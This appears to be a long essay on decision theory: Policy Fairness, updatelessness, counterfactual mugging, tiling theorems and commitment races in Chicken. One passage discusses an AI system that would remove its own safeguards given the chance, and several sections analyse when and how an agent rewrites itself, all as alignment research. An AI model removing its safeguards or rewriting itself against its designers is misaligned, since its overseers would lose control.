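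Kavka's contract may violate the condition too. Suppose one man has a hypnotist implant the intention to drink the toxin, while another sits through a sham session and forms the intention on his own. Both will drink it. If the billionaire pays only the second man, the payment depends on how each man formed his intention.

Policy Fairness can hold even when an agent is punished for how it thinks. Suppose an agent uses theory X, cannot rewrite itself, and knows that the mind police will destroy it for using X whatever it does. All its policies then have the same expected utility, so the condition holds. The condition fails only if the agent could escape by switching to another theory that makes the same choices. It also depends on the agent's own expectations, so an agent that has never heard of the mind police may regard the world as fair until they arrive.

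Skalse's boxes satisfy Policy Fairness for some agents but not for others. A follower of X who knows its own theory expects the opaque box to be empty if it takes that box, because X must then have permitted it. If it could first rewrite itself to follow a theory that takes the opaque box, while X continued to permit only the transparent one, it would expect $2,000 from taking the opaque box. The same behaviour has two different values, so the problem breaks Policy Fairness for followers of X who can rewrite themselves in this way. For an agent that follows Y, the money depends only on the box it takes. Policy Fairness therefore gives Skalse a principle for excluding the problem, but it applies to a problem together with a particular agent, which makes it awkward for ranking theories.

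Other cases in the literature fail the broader test because they reward how an agent reasons, which Yudkowsky calls its "ritual of cognition". In Troll Bridge, the result of crossing depends on why the agent crossed. *Doubts about Updatelessness* applies Yudkowsky's phrase to counterlogical mugging, in which inductors A and B earn different amounts because Omega's alteration affects different parts of their reasoning.

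### Problems that an agent could learn

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies decision theory through learning theory, uses a different test. Her agents start out ignorant, so a problem counts as fair only if an agent could learn how the payoffs depend on its policy. If nothing in the agent's experience reveals a predictor's rule, the agent's payoff is a poor measure of how well it learns.

Some problems that reward an agent for how it thinks pass this test. One example is a repeated version of Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the predictor tries to simulate the agent before each round and succeeds unless the agent runs programs that take too much computation to simulate. Kosoy argues that the agent can learn a partial rule: if it runs no such programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. This rule covers the agent's calculations as well as its choices, but the agent can still learn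 it if its prior allows for the possibility that running a program has side effects.

The test is stricter in other cases. An agent may find it hard to discover that a predictor responds to its action probabilities, because it only sees the actions it takes. Kosoy thinks a complicated partial model could capture such a predictor, but does not think one could capture counterfactual mugging, which easily counts as fair under Policy Fairness. An agent that the mind police destroy at their first meeting learns nothing, but users of X would get plenty of evidence from an Omega that took $10 from them every day.

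Demski objected that an agent may need to get the first round right. If both players can think for a long time before they meet, and the predictor is likely to be correct even in the first round, an agent that was predictably going to take one box would do better in that round, whatever happened afterwards. Kosoy asked how the agent could know in advance that the predictor was reliable. Demski suggested that it could first practise on smaller problems of the same kind during its thinking time, and might notice that deciding early often leads to a better result. If such practice counts as experience, Kosoy's test also covers many one-off problems. The agent must still have a description of the predictor accurate enough to practise on.

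### A copy that believes the second prime is 4

The mugging about the second prime number, from the 2018 discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, is a hard case for any test of fairness. In this problem, Omega copies the agent and edits the copy's prior until the copy believes that the second prime is 4. Omega then asks the copy for money, and pays the real agent only if the copy agrees.

This Omega is unfair if a policy covers only the observations an agent might make in normal operation. Two agents could respond identically to everything they could observe, even though one looks up small primes in a stored list and the other works them out by division each time. Omega can mislead the first agent's copy by changing one entry in its list. To mislead the second agent's copy, Omega has to interfere with division, which may disrupt many of the copy's other beliefs, including those about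 the payment. The copies may then answer differently and earn the two agents different amounts.

The verdict can change if a policy also covers states of belief, as Demski and colleagues propose for uncertainty about calculations. A policy could then include "Pay when certain that the second prime is 4", and an Omega that rewarded this would be rewarding a policy. But the policy still doesn't determine what the copy will believe after the editing, so applying Policy Fairness here requires first deciding which edited states of belief the agent is responsible for.

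Demski, who had defended using the agent's own prior, changed his mind about such cases during the discussion. He first called them unfair, but admitted he was unsure what distinguished them from ordinary counterfactual mugging. He then turned to the idea of a bargain between the agent and its edited copy.

Suppose that, before either party to the bargain knows what Omega will do, each thinks Omega is equally likely to ask it for $10 or to give it $1 million if the other would have paid. The agent's expected gains are as follows, and the copy's are the same with the roles reversed.

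| | Copy would pay | Copy would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | +$499,995 | −$5 |
| Agent would refuse | +$500,000 | $0 |

Each gains $5 by refusing, whatever the other does, but both are far better off if both pay. If they cooperate, as Demski expected of agents that decide alike, the agent need not dismiss the problem as unfair. But the bargain works only if the editing leaves the copy's way of deciding largely intact. If Omega also made the copy unable to recognise a good bargain, the agent's willingness to cooperate would achieve nothing.

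The commenter who had proposed the second prime later agreed that an agent probably shouldn't pay in that case, unless Omega was editing the copy very drastically. He now thought the main difficulty was understanding in detail how Omega evaluates such a supposition, rather than designing the agent. *Doubts about Updatelessness* is less hopeful about bargains of this kind. It describes changing an inductor's traders as "tampering with the agent's prior", and says it is unreasonable to expect a policy to work for an agent that someone else has given absurd beliefs.

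### Whether the richer agent chose better

Yudkowsky became interested in fairness because he wanted to judge decision theories by their results. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) similarly count it as a benefit of their theory that it maximises wealth in many problems where causal and evidential agents do badly. This argument needs some limit on which problems count, since a suitable mind police could make the followers of any theory poor.

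Many causal decision theorists deny that wealth shows which choice was rational, even in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will be rich. In Joyce's 1999 version of the argument, Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes only one. Rachel admits that she would like to be Irene's type, because the predictor leaves a million dollars for people like Irene. But she says she envies Irene's options, not her choice, because $1,000 was the most Rachel could get from the boxes in front of her.

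As Skalse points out, Joyce's reply doesn't work for the boxes whose contents depend on theory X, because they hold the same amounts whoever is choosing. A follower of X who leaves with $1,000 had the same $2,000 available as a follower of Y. A defender of X has to appeal instead to the difference between the two followers' beliefs.

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he thinks their account is wrong. His blackmail example shows why an appeal to wealth may fail to persuade. Each side can claim the better result, because those who pay are richer if one starts counting after the threat is made, but people known to refuse may be richer on average if one starts before it.

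A sceptic can make the same complaint about fairness itself. Causal decision theorists can say that only actions already taken should count, and then their theory never loses. Yudkowsky widened the class of fair problems to include predicted choices, for which he had a theory, and updateless decision theory needs an even wider class. Each theory does best on the problems its defenders call fair. If they can exclude any problem it does badly on, its perfect record on the rest is not evidence for it.

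Defenders can answer that a problem should count as fair only if its payoffs depend solely on the agent's policy, because then any agent that adopts the best policy gets the best result, however it reasoned. Such a problem tests whether a theory can find that policy. The mind police problem doesn't, because users of X lose even if they choose perfectly. Some restriction of this kind is also unavoidable, since if every problem counted, every theory would be beaten on some problem. Weighting problems by how often agents meet them would give a ranking, but it would hold only for that mix of problems.

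This answer is convincing for the mind police but much less so for Kavka's billionaire, because a person has some control over his intentions and the billionaire pays him if he forms the right one. It is also less convincing for an agent that can change its own reasoning, since that agent could switch to choosing alphabetically just before Yudkowsky's predictor fills the boxes. Such an agent can choose how it thinks as well as what it does, so excluding rewards for ways of thinking needs some further justification.

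The predictors people meet rarely satisfy Policy Fairness. Lenders and employers cannot run an applicant's program on every possible observation, so they go by character and by the reasons people give for what they do. Suppose two borrowers would both certainly repay a loan worth $1,000 to each of them. One never considers keeping the money, while the other works out each time that repaying is to his advantage. A lender who senses the difference might lend to the first 90 per cent of the time and to the second only 60 per cent. The first borrower then expects $900 and the second $600, even though their policies on repayment are the same.

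The lender looks at borrowers' thoughts only because they help him guess who will repay, and with perfect information he would treat both borrowers alike. Policy Fairness could therefore be a reasonable idealisation for lenders who predict well, as long as their remaining errors don't favour one way of thinking over another. It would not suit a friend who wants to be liked for reasons other than advantage, because the friend would still care why people act as they do, even with better information about what they will do. In both cases, the second borrower might do better if he could stop calculating before anyone judged him.

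## An agent that may rewrite itself before the test

Unlike a borrower, who can do little about the way he thinks, a program may be able to edit its own code. Suppose an updating agent learns today that Omega will play counterfactual mugging with it tomorrow, for the usual stakes of $10 and $100. If the agent stays as it is, it will refuse to pay after heads, Omega will predict this, and the agent will win nothing. Someone offers to turn it into an agent that pays. Omega has not tossed the coin yet, so the change is worth $45 by the agent's current beliefs, and the agent should accept at any price below that.

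An updateless agent would pay nothing for the same change, because it was going to pay Omega anyway. The strongest argument for full updatelessness is that only an updateless agent will leave itself unchanged, since any other agent has a reason to change how it decides. The argument also counts against causal decision theory. A causal agent that can rewrite itself before Omega examines it will turn itself into a one-boxer, because doing so causes Omega to put $1,000,000 in the large box.

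*Doubts about Updatelessness* states the argument in terms of a "caring measure", the weight (probability times utility) that an agent gives to each possible world. Learning changes the weights. If one possible world can affect another, the earlier self may foresee the later self doing things that the earlier self would count as mistakes, and so have a reason to prevent them. The essay adds that even an updateless agent changes its weights once. To evaluate a policy, it supposes that it has chosen that policy, which sets the weight of every world where it chose a different one to zero.

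Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so that they repeat like tiles on a plane. They define this through trust, where an agent trusts a later agent if it would not prefer to modify the later one, given the opportunity. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a late-2024 description of his research programme, Demski calls an agent design "no good" in some sense if an agent built to it would turn itself into something else. He says this test rules out most existing decision theories.

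Demski cares about the test because of AI safety. If an AI system would remove its own safeguards given the chance, its builders are in effect fighting it. He therefore wants safeguards that the system would choose to keep, even if nobody plans to let it rewrite itself. A commenter preferred to assume that some part of the system stays fixed, which might make useful results easier to prove. Demski replied that a system whose workings people do not understand may contain inner agents with their own views about self-improvement.

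However, the argument from self-modification supports less than full updatelessness. The updating agent values the change at $45 only because Omega has not tossed the coin. Once the agent has seen heads, the change is worth −$10 and the agent will turn it down. Likewise, a causal agent has no reason to become a one-boxer if Omega has already made its prediction. An agent that rewrites itself today will judge tomorrow's games by today's beliefs, including everything it has already learned. It will then have no further reason to change, so it is stable without being updateless about its past. If the mugging uses a digit of π, the result depends on whether the agent calculates the digit before it can rewrite itself.

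### A rewrite that exploits the simulation

*Doubts about Updatelessness* considers an agent that already knows the digit and how Omega will alter its beliefs. The stakes are a $1 payment if the digit is 0 and a $2 gain if it is 1. The agent does better by rewriting itself to pay exactly when its beliefs show the kind of damage that Omega's alteration causes than by rewriting itself to always pay.

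For example, the agent could calculate the digit twice, once by an obvious method that Omega will alter and once by an obscure method that Omega will miss. It would pay only if the results disagreed. When the digit really is 0, the results agree and the agent keeps its dollar. When the digit is 1, Omega's altered copy finds a disagreement and pays, so the real agent receives $2. If both digits are equally common over many games, the agent averages $1 a game.

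The rewrite works only if Omega simulates the agent as it is after the rewrite. Suppose the digit is 1, but Omega starts its simulation from the agent as it was before the rewrite, with the digit set to 0. The simulated agent calculates a 0, concludes that Omega will ask it for a real dollar, and rewrites itself to refuse. Omega then gives the real agent nothing.

| What the agent does | Average gain if Omega simulates the agent after the rewrite | Average gain if Omega simulates the agent from before the rewrite |
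|---|---|---|
| Calculates the digit, then rewrites itself to pay only on signs of tampering | +$1.00 | $0 |
| Rewrites itself to pay whenever asked, then calculates the digit | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |

An agent that commits before calculating gets 50 cents in either case, because the simulated agent makes the same commitment before the altered digit can affect it. But an agent that already knows the digit doesn't want to become an agent that commits this way. It wants a successor designed for one particular Omega, and it would need a different successor for an Omega that altered different calculations. So being able to rewrite itself doesn't lead such an agent to procedure-level updatelessness.

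### Handing control to a more capable self

An agent that commits itself early still has to decide what to commit to. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant argues that this is much harder when the agent is uncertain about mathematics than when it is uncertain about a coin flip. In the simple models where updatelessness is clearly defined, the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs from the start, so its later selves observe more but reason no better. The earliest self can therefore write a table that lists an action for each observation, and the later selves can follow it without any further reasoning.

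When the uncertainty is about mathematics, the agent's later selves are more capable than its earliest self. The earliest self cannot list a response to everything they might work out. Suppose they will settle 300 yes-or-no questions. A complete table of responses would need a row for each of the 2^300 possible sets of answers, or about 2 × 10^90 rows, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The earliest self instead has to choose a complicated program to run later, without understanding everything the program will do.

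Garrabrant calls this a problem of *robust delegation*, in which a limited agent tries to get a more powerful one to do its bidding. In most examples the limited agent is a human and the powerful agent is an AI. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the other, but it can easily lose control. Garrabrant thinks an agent can be stable over time only if a single centre of control governs all its selves. This centre must be simple enough for the earliest self to follow, and the latest self must use all its power on the centre's behalf.

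When policy selection is applied to counterlogical mugging, the early market selects the program "pay whenever Omega asks", whose behavior is already predictable. The program "take the action that looks best at the late prices" is just as short but harder to evaluate, because the action it will take is not yet known. It can be rated only by whether the late prices seem trustworthy in general.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* suggests that the agent rely on something more reliable than its own early beliefs. It assumes that a formal system already exists for reasoning about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If that system proves that another strategy would have earned a certain utility, the agent trusts the proof at least as much as its own intuition. This could substitute for updatelessness, but only after someone has solved the problem of untaken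 actions that makes Troll Bridge difficult.

### A theorem about choosing the whole policy

Early work on tiling studied agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. Demski has since lost interest in that approach. *Understanding Trust*, his 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport, instead studies agents that maximise expected utility. The three researchers knew of no earlier published tiling theorem for updateless decision theory, and they describe their own results as mathematical sketches.

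Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once. It states that, under Policy Fairness, the agent does not strictly prefer any policy that involves self-modification. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Let π be any self-modifying policy. Its effective version, eff(π), produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.
2. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, taking its effective version again changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
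3. The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective behaviour, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. So for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good policy that leaves the agent as it is.

The theorem allows the agent to rewrite itself when doing so is exactly as good as staying the same. It also doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be sensible. An agent that refuses Omega's game on Earth because it hopes for a reward in Lizard World also satisfies the theorem and has no wish to improve its prior, so a way of deciding can be stable even when it is bad.

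Demski and colleagues raise a different objection, that UDT 1.1 makes one choice that covers everything, so no part of the agent ever has to trust another part. Even if the agent repeats the calculation each time it acts, it does no significant reasoning about its other selves. They want theorems to respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in 2013 called the *Vingean Principle*: an agent should be able to trust another agent by reasoning about that agent's general properties, without predicting exactly what it will do.

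*Reflective oracles*, an older tool for studying self-trust, do not meet this requirement either. They are hypothetical devices that let an agent reason about itself and similar agents by looking ahead to the result of any computation, including its own. As Demski points out in *Seeking Collaborators*, it is easy to trust someone if you can foresee everything they will do.

### Trusting a choice that the agent has not made yet

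UDT 1.0 is a better test of trust because it chooses its response to each observation separately, but this may also give it a good reason to rewrite itself. In the problem with the red and green buttons, suppose the agent thinks on its first turn that it has a 90 per cent chance of pressing red on its second. Pressing red now is then worth $4.50 on average, and pressing green is worth $1. Pressing green and altering itself to press green next time is worth $10, so the agent strictly prefers to do that if it can.

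Theorem 2 rules out such cases by assumption. It requires Policy Coordination, which says that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The buttons violate this condition because pressing green twice is a better policy than pressing red twice, but pressing green looks worse on each turn. Under Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.0 agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because the agent's trust in itself rests only on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

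Theorem 3 has the same conclusion, but its five assumptions are closer to how an agent might reason about itself. The table applies these assumptions to an agent that can rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay after heads.

| Assumption | What it requires | In counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response cannot itself be a self-modification | Rewiring fixes only what the agent does after heads |
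| Fine-Grained Fairness | The action is worth as much as its harmless counterpart, given that the agent would make the fixed response anyway | Rewiring is worth $45, the same as pretending to rewire and then paying |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the agent knows only that its later response comes from the best pair of responses, it expects at least what that pair is worth | It expects at least $45 without knowing that the response is to pay |
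| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair | Paying looks best both by itself and as part of a plan |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that its later response will be whichever one UDT 1.0 rates highest | It knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 after heads, but need not know what it will do |

The proof compares the value of rewiring with the value of leaving the agent alone:

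```
    value of rewiring before the toss
 =  value of pretending to rewire, if the agent pays after heads
       (Fine-Grained Fairness)
 <= value of the best pair: a harmless action now
       and a response after heads
 <= value of the best harmless action now, if the response
       after heads comes from the best pair
       (Faith in Joint Argmax)
 =  value of the best harmless action now, if the response
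       after heads is the one that looks best by itself
       (Action Coordination)
 =  value of the best harmless action now
       (Knowledge of Decision Procedure)
```

The last step works because the agent is already certain of the supposition in the line above, so supposing it adds nothing. Rewiring is therefore no better than some action that leaves the agent unchanged. The proof fails for an updating agent, which knows that it will refuse after heads, so leaving itself unchanged is worth nothing and rewiring is worth $45.

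An earlier version, Theorem 4 in an appendix, has a stricter coordination rule, under which learning one of the agent's responses must never change which other response is best. Dai's game with two copies breaks this rule, because a copy would choose B if it knew the other would choose A. The version in the main text requires only that the separate choice agree with the best pair.

Demski and colleagues admit two weaknesses in the proof of Theorem 3. One is that the agent needs expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to contradictions. In 2013, Christiano and others proposed a system of probabilities that can refer to themselves without contradiction, but no real computer could run it. The other weakness is that Faith in Joint Argmax is a very strong assumption. It requires the agent to rate its future choice as highly as it would if it knew what the choice was, even though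 it may not know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it, and say that it almost violates the Vingean Principle.

A small doubt about its own later reasoning is enough to make the agent want to rewrite itself. Suppose before the toss the agent values paying at $45 and refusing at $0, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its later calculation will favour refusing. Staying as it is is then worth 0.9 × $45 = $40.50. Rewriting itself to pay is worth $45, so the agent would give up to $4.50 for the change. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this doubt, although a real agent that has not finished its calculations would often have it.

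The limits on self-modification are also severe, as the paper concedes, since each change affects only one response and never fails. According to the paper, these limits can probably be relaxed but not removed entirely, especially for agents that learn. A permanent change affects infinitely many future responses, so an agent can never observe all its consequences and learn whether it was a good idea.

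### Treating a change of belief as an observation

Both weaknesses arise because a real agent is not *logically omniscient*, meaning that it does not know everything that follows from its beliefs. To avoid assuming omniscience, Demski and colleagues start from the logical inductor and explain its rules by comparison with the usual argument for probability theory. In that argument, a bookmaker offers a set of bets that an agent will accept but is certain to lose money on. The test is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. In mathematics, there is no sharp line between what the agent knows and what it doesn't, because some consequences of its beliefs are easier to find than others. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that a bookmaker cannot *easily* exploit the agent.

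This weaker requirement leaves an inductor's early beliefs almost arbitrary, so they are a poor basis for commitments. Also, when the agent calculates, the only clear observation it can respond to is its whole state of belief. It cannot tell how likely it is to reach each state, because a sentence describing one is too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability.

Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction supplies the missing probabilities. It starts with an ordinary logical inductor whose prices already obey the basic laws of probability each day. It calls the sentences that the market prices "small" and all longer ones "large". Nobody can exploit the prices of large sentences yet, so Eisenstat is free to set them by these rules:

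- Small sentences keep the inductor's prices, apart from some rounding.
- If the agent supposes that a certain list will be the market's price list on a later day, its probability for each sentence becomes the price on that list.
- If it supposes lists for several days, the list for the latest day determines its probabilities.
- Its price for a sentence today must equal the average of the prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely each list is.

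Suppose "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today, and tomorrow's list will price it at either 90 cents or 30 cents. The last rule then gives the 90-cent list a probability of ⅓ and the 30-cent list a probability of ⅔, because ⅓ × 90 + ⅔ × 30 = 50. Today's price for every other sentence must be the average of its prices on the two lists, weighted by the same probabilities. If another sentence will cost 60 cents on the first list and 30 cents on the second, it must cost 40 cents today.

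An overnight change in prices is now an ordinary Bayesian update on the observation "this is tomorrow's price list". The agent can choose a policy that gives an action for each possible list, weighting the lists by their probabilities as it would heads and tails. Rounding keeps the number of lists finite. Demski and colleagues also propose a version without rounding, in which the agent considers how close tomorrow's prices will be to any given list.

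But the rules allow the agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, which defeats their purpose. The average is then correct because there is only one list to average over. This certainty would be useless for choosing a policy. The agent would give every other list a probability of zero, so its responses to those lists would not affect expected utility, and it would have no reason to choose them well. The market's small beliefs probably imply that prices will change, so the agent's large and small beliefs would conflict. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal needs further rules.

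Besides Soto's rule about general statements and their instances, Demski and colleagues suggest a rule that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus that of B. They conjecture that some combination of such rules would let UDT 1.0 work under logical uncertainty and would lead to a more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic", tiling theorem.

### Attempts to remove omniscience

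Soto and Demski had already tried to build such an agent in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 report. They added enough conditions to logical induction to specify a version of updateless decision theory. *Understanding Trust* says that this version "is not a very good one" and that the work did not produce a tiling theorem. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* points to an appendix of the 2023 report about a deeper difficulty, that it may be metaphysically impossible to treat logical updatelessness as caring about real alternative worlds where mathematics is different.

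Soto explains in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an updateless agent will decline to use later information if it expects, based on its prior, that doing so would be harmful, for example because other agents would exploit the agent. One reader of the 2023 report preferred an agent that is updateless about observations but not about calculations. If this agent foresaw a mugging that depended on a mathematical fact, it could bind itself in another way, such as building another agent that would pay. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose badly. The reader accepted that the agent would lose some value but thought such muggings would be rare. This answer is reasonable if one only wants an agent that does well in practice, but it gives up the claim that the agent would never wish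 to be different.

Results for agents without omniscience remain scarce. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited tiling theorem by Eisenstat for a decision theory that uses logical induction. Demski's second tiling paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), instead improves how self-modification is modeled. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* of January 2026, the earlier paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects were certain, whereas the new one gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers this an incremental improvement. The change he describes makes self-modification more realistic but does not concern what the agent can calculate.

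An anonymous draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to go further. It allows the agent's estimate of its future choice to fall short of the true maximum by some amount ε. The error does not grow in the proof of Theorem 3, so a self-modification can look at most ε better than leaving the agent alone. This part of the argument is sound. In the example of the agent that doubted its later calculation, ε is $4.50.

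The draft then argues that if the agent faces the same kind of choice repeatedly, it will learn from its rewards and its average error will shrink to zero. But the average can shrink to zero even if the agent still wants to rewrite itself on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A single rewrite could end the pattern, because an agent that rewrites itself on round 10 may decide differently afterwards. The result is therefore much weaker than Theorem 3, in which the agent never strictly prefers a self-modification.

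The agent in the draft also compares its options at each round's current prices. If it has calculated a digit by then, its prices already reflect the answer, so the result does not make it updateless about its own calculations. The proof also relies on the extra rules for beliefs that *Understanding Trust* only conjectures would help.

One step in the draft does not follow. The draft uses a lemma to avoid an assumption that its author finds too restrictive. The lemma shows that two ways of valuing a response agree for any response with positive probability, but the draft then treats them as agreeing for all responses. The lemma also assumes a deterministic policy, under which every response but one has zero probability. It therefore does not settle what would have happened after those other responses, which is the hard part of the problem.

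The draft has another route that avoids this step, in which the agent commits to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, though more and more rarely. This requires each pair to have a fixed average payoff that the agent can observe, including on exploration rounds. A troll that blows up the bridge only on those rounds breaks that requirement. According to the draft, an agent that acts only once cannot use this route, so it does not cover a single mugging like Nesov's. Without omniscience, the draft offers at most a result about repeated choices under these conditions, and nobody appears to have reviewed it.

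Other recent work relaxes the requirement that an agent keep its prior forever. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes agents that allow some changes to their probabilities without fully updating on evidence. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he suggests that such an agent could act on behalf of a prior it does not yet know. He hopes to extend the idea to unknown values, so that an AI could serve people who are still unsure what they want.

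Demski now gives perfecting decision theory a lower priority. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, he wants to model something a little closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. He uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other. Both inductors update on what they learn.

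## Two agents that each want to commit first

Omega gains nothing from the games it sets up, so it never tries to get a better deal by committing before the agent does. An opponent with its own goals may do that. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or dare, meaning keep going. In a 2023 post on LessWrong, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin analyse a version in which a driver who dares gets 0 if the other swerves, a driver who swerves gets -1 if the other dares, and each gets -10 if they crash. The table below adds a payoff of -0.5 each if both swerve, and lists Alice's payoff first.

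| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Bob swerves, Alice does best to dare, and if he dares, she does best to swerve. The same holds for Bob.

### Against a player that responds

In the version Macé and colleagues study, one player perfectly predicts the other and moves first. If Bob is the predictor, he works out Alice's policy and makes his best move against it. Alice sees his move before she makes hers.

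| Alice's policy | Bob's best move | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | Dare | −1 |
| Do the opposite of what Bob does | Dare | −1 |
| Copy what Bob does | Swerve | −0.5 |
| Always dare | Swerve | 0 |

An updating Alice follows the second policy, because she makes the best response to whatever she sees, and so she always finds Bob daring. An updateless Alice compares the policies in advance and chooses to dare whatever happens. She would lose 10 if she carried out this threat, but Bob swerves, so she never has to. Bob moves first, but his move depends on what Alice is disposed to do, as in Newcomb's problem.

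In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski concludes that an updateless agent generally has an advantage over agents that update. It can bully them, or commit to ignoring their bullying, and they can only choose their best response. This assumes the players can find out each other's strategies. If Bob could not predict Alice at all, her commitment would not affect his move.

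### Two updateless players

Alice's advantage disappears if Bob is updateless too. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen between "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care, for example, whether someone's past malice produced their present options. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each has a reason to commit before the other, and before thinking the matter through.

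Suppose Alice thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Bob has already committed to daring, and that otherwise he will respond to her policy. Always daring is then worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 to her. Swerving whenever he dares is worth −1, since Bob will dare in either case. She therefore commits to daring. If Bob has the same beliefs about her, he does the same, and they crash. Both calculated correctly, but from priors that were badly wrong about each other. The break-even point is 10 per cent, so if Bob had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Alice had already committed, he would have valued daring at −2 and swerved.

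Two exact copies that knew they were copies would avoid the crash. Each would see that the other will make the same choice, so daring leads to −10 and swerving to −0.5. Demski says that people once hoped updateless agents in general would cooperate through this kind of reasoning. So far, models of how they might do this cover only special cases or rely on unrealistic assumptions.

A commenter objected to Soto that it is odd to speak of a race between two programs whose outputs are already mathematical facts, since such agents only discover what they were always going to do. Soto replied that neither agent knows these facts when it starts to think. One of them can settle its decision early in its reasoning, where the other can foresee it, but it will then have thought less about the decision.

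### Harder choices with less thought

Demski (2019) argues that this drawback grows as the agents try to get ahead of each other. An updateless agent always prefers to choose earlier if one of its options is to decide later. It wants to understand how the other agent's behaviour depends on its own, and then choose the policy that shapes that behaviour to its advantage. The other agent is trying to do the same.

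Each step back gives the agent more options. In Chicken there are two actions, and four policies that respond to the other player's action. There are 2^4 = 16 rules for responding to the other player's policy, and 2^16 = 65,536 for responding to one of those rules. But the agent must also decide sooner, and in a simpler and more predictable way, if its commitment is to influence the other agent. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". He finds that two people who choose policies early have more options and less time than two people who choose actions late.

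His other objection is that two agents may not share a prior. An agent can coordinate with its own possible selves by stepping behind a veil of ignorance, where it sets aside what it has learned and asks what would be best for all of them. This works because those selves have the same prior. Different people's beliefs largely agree because they have spent a long time learning about the same world, but an agent behind the veil sets that learning aside. Alice therefore cannot tell from behind her veil whether Bob puts the chance of a committed opponent at 5 per cent or 20.

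Demski therefore thinks that agents need to learn in order to coordinate. Most explanations of how players come to predict each other correctly involve playing a game many times, in reality or in imagination. In his account, even agents that reason by proof fit this pattern. FairBot is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. Working out what it does resembles running a repeated game in which a statement counts as proved at one stage only if it has held at every earlier stage. In this game FairBot plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again.

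Repetition alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because the Folk Theorem implies that rational players of a repeated game can settle into many stable patterns, some of them very bad for everyone. Demski tentatively suggested looking for agents that *learn* to be updateless, meaning that they come to handle the right problems correctly without relying on a fixed prior. Veils built from experience might match better, but he did not know whether this would be enough for agents to coordinate.

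### What an agent can lose by learning

A discussion beneath Demski's post describes a game of Chicken that the more powerful player loses. A computer that can simulate its human opponent's decisions picks the action with the best payoff it can prove. The human reasons that if he commits to going straight, the computer will simulate this, prove that he will not swerve, and swerve itself. So he goes straight. A commenter defending the computer first suggested that it could crash on purpose, because an opponent who foresaw this would never have gone straight. He later accepted that the program he had written would swerve, provided the human trusts the computer's proof system to be consistent. The fault is the same as in Agent Simulates Predictor, where an agent calculates a prediction and then treats it as fixed.

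Soto argued in 2024 that every agent faces such a trade-off. By letting her action depend on what she learns about Bob, Alice can avoid a crash if he has already committed. But her action then depends on something Bob controls, and he can exploit this. This can happen even if she doesn't see him move, because she may conclude that he is likely to dare just by thinking about his incentives. She might then wish she had committed before thinking.

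An agent would not get this protection by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. Soto gave the same reason against a general rule for *f*. The agent must choose the rule for what to use before it learns. Soto and Demski left that choice open in their 2023 report.

### Whether an agent can have both

Soto considers it impossible by definition to get the full benefits of both learning and updatelessness. The policy-selection agent described earlier seems to be a counterexample, because it uses a digit of π to win a bet, ignores the same digit when Omega asks for money, and so loses nothing in either game. Soto allows for such cases, saying that an agent that expects to need a digit only for a question on a television quiz could commit itself to calculating the digit during the quiz and forgetting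 it afterwards. But he argues that agents usually cannot foresee all the situations in which a piece of information will help or harm them.

Chicken is harder because the same response brings both the benefit and the harm. Suppose again that there is a 5 per cent chance that Bob is committed to daring, and that otherwise he responds to Alice's policy.

| What Alice does | Bob is committed | Bob responds | Average |
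|---|---|---|---|
| Always dares | −10 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Swerves if Bob dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gets both benefits in full | −1 | 0 | −0.05 |

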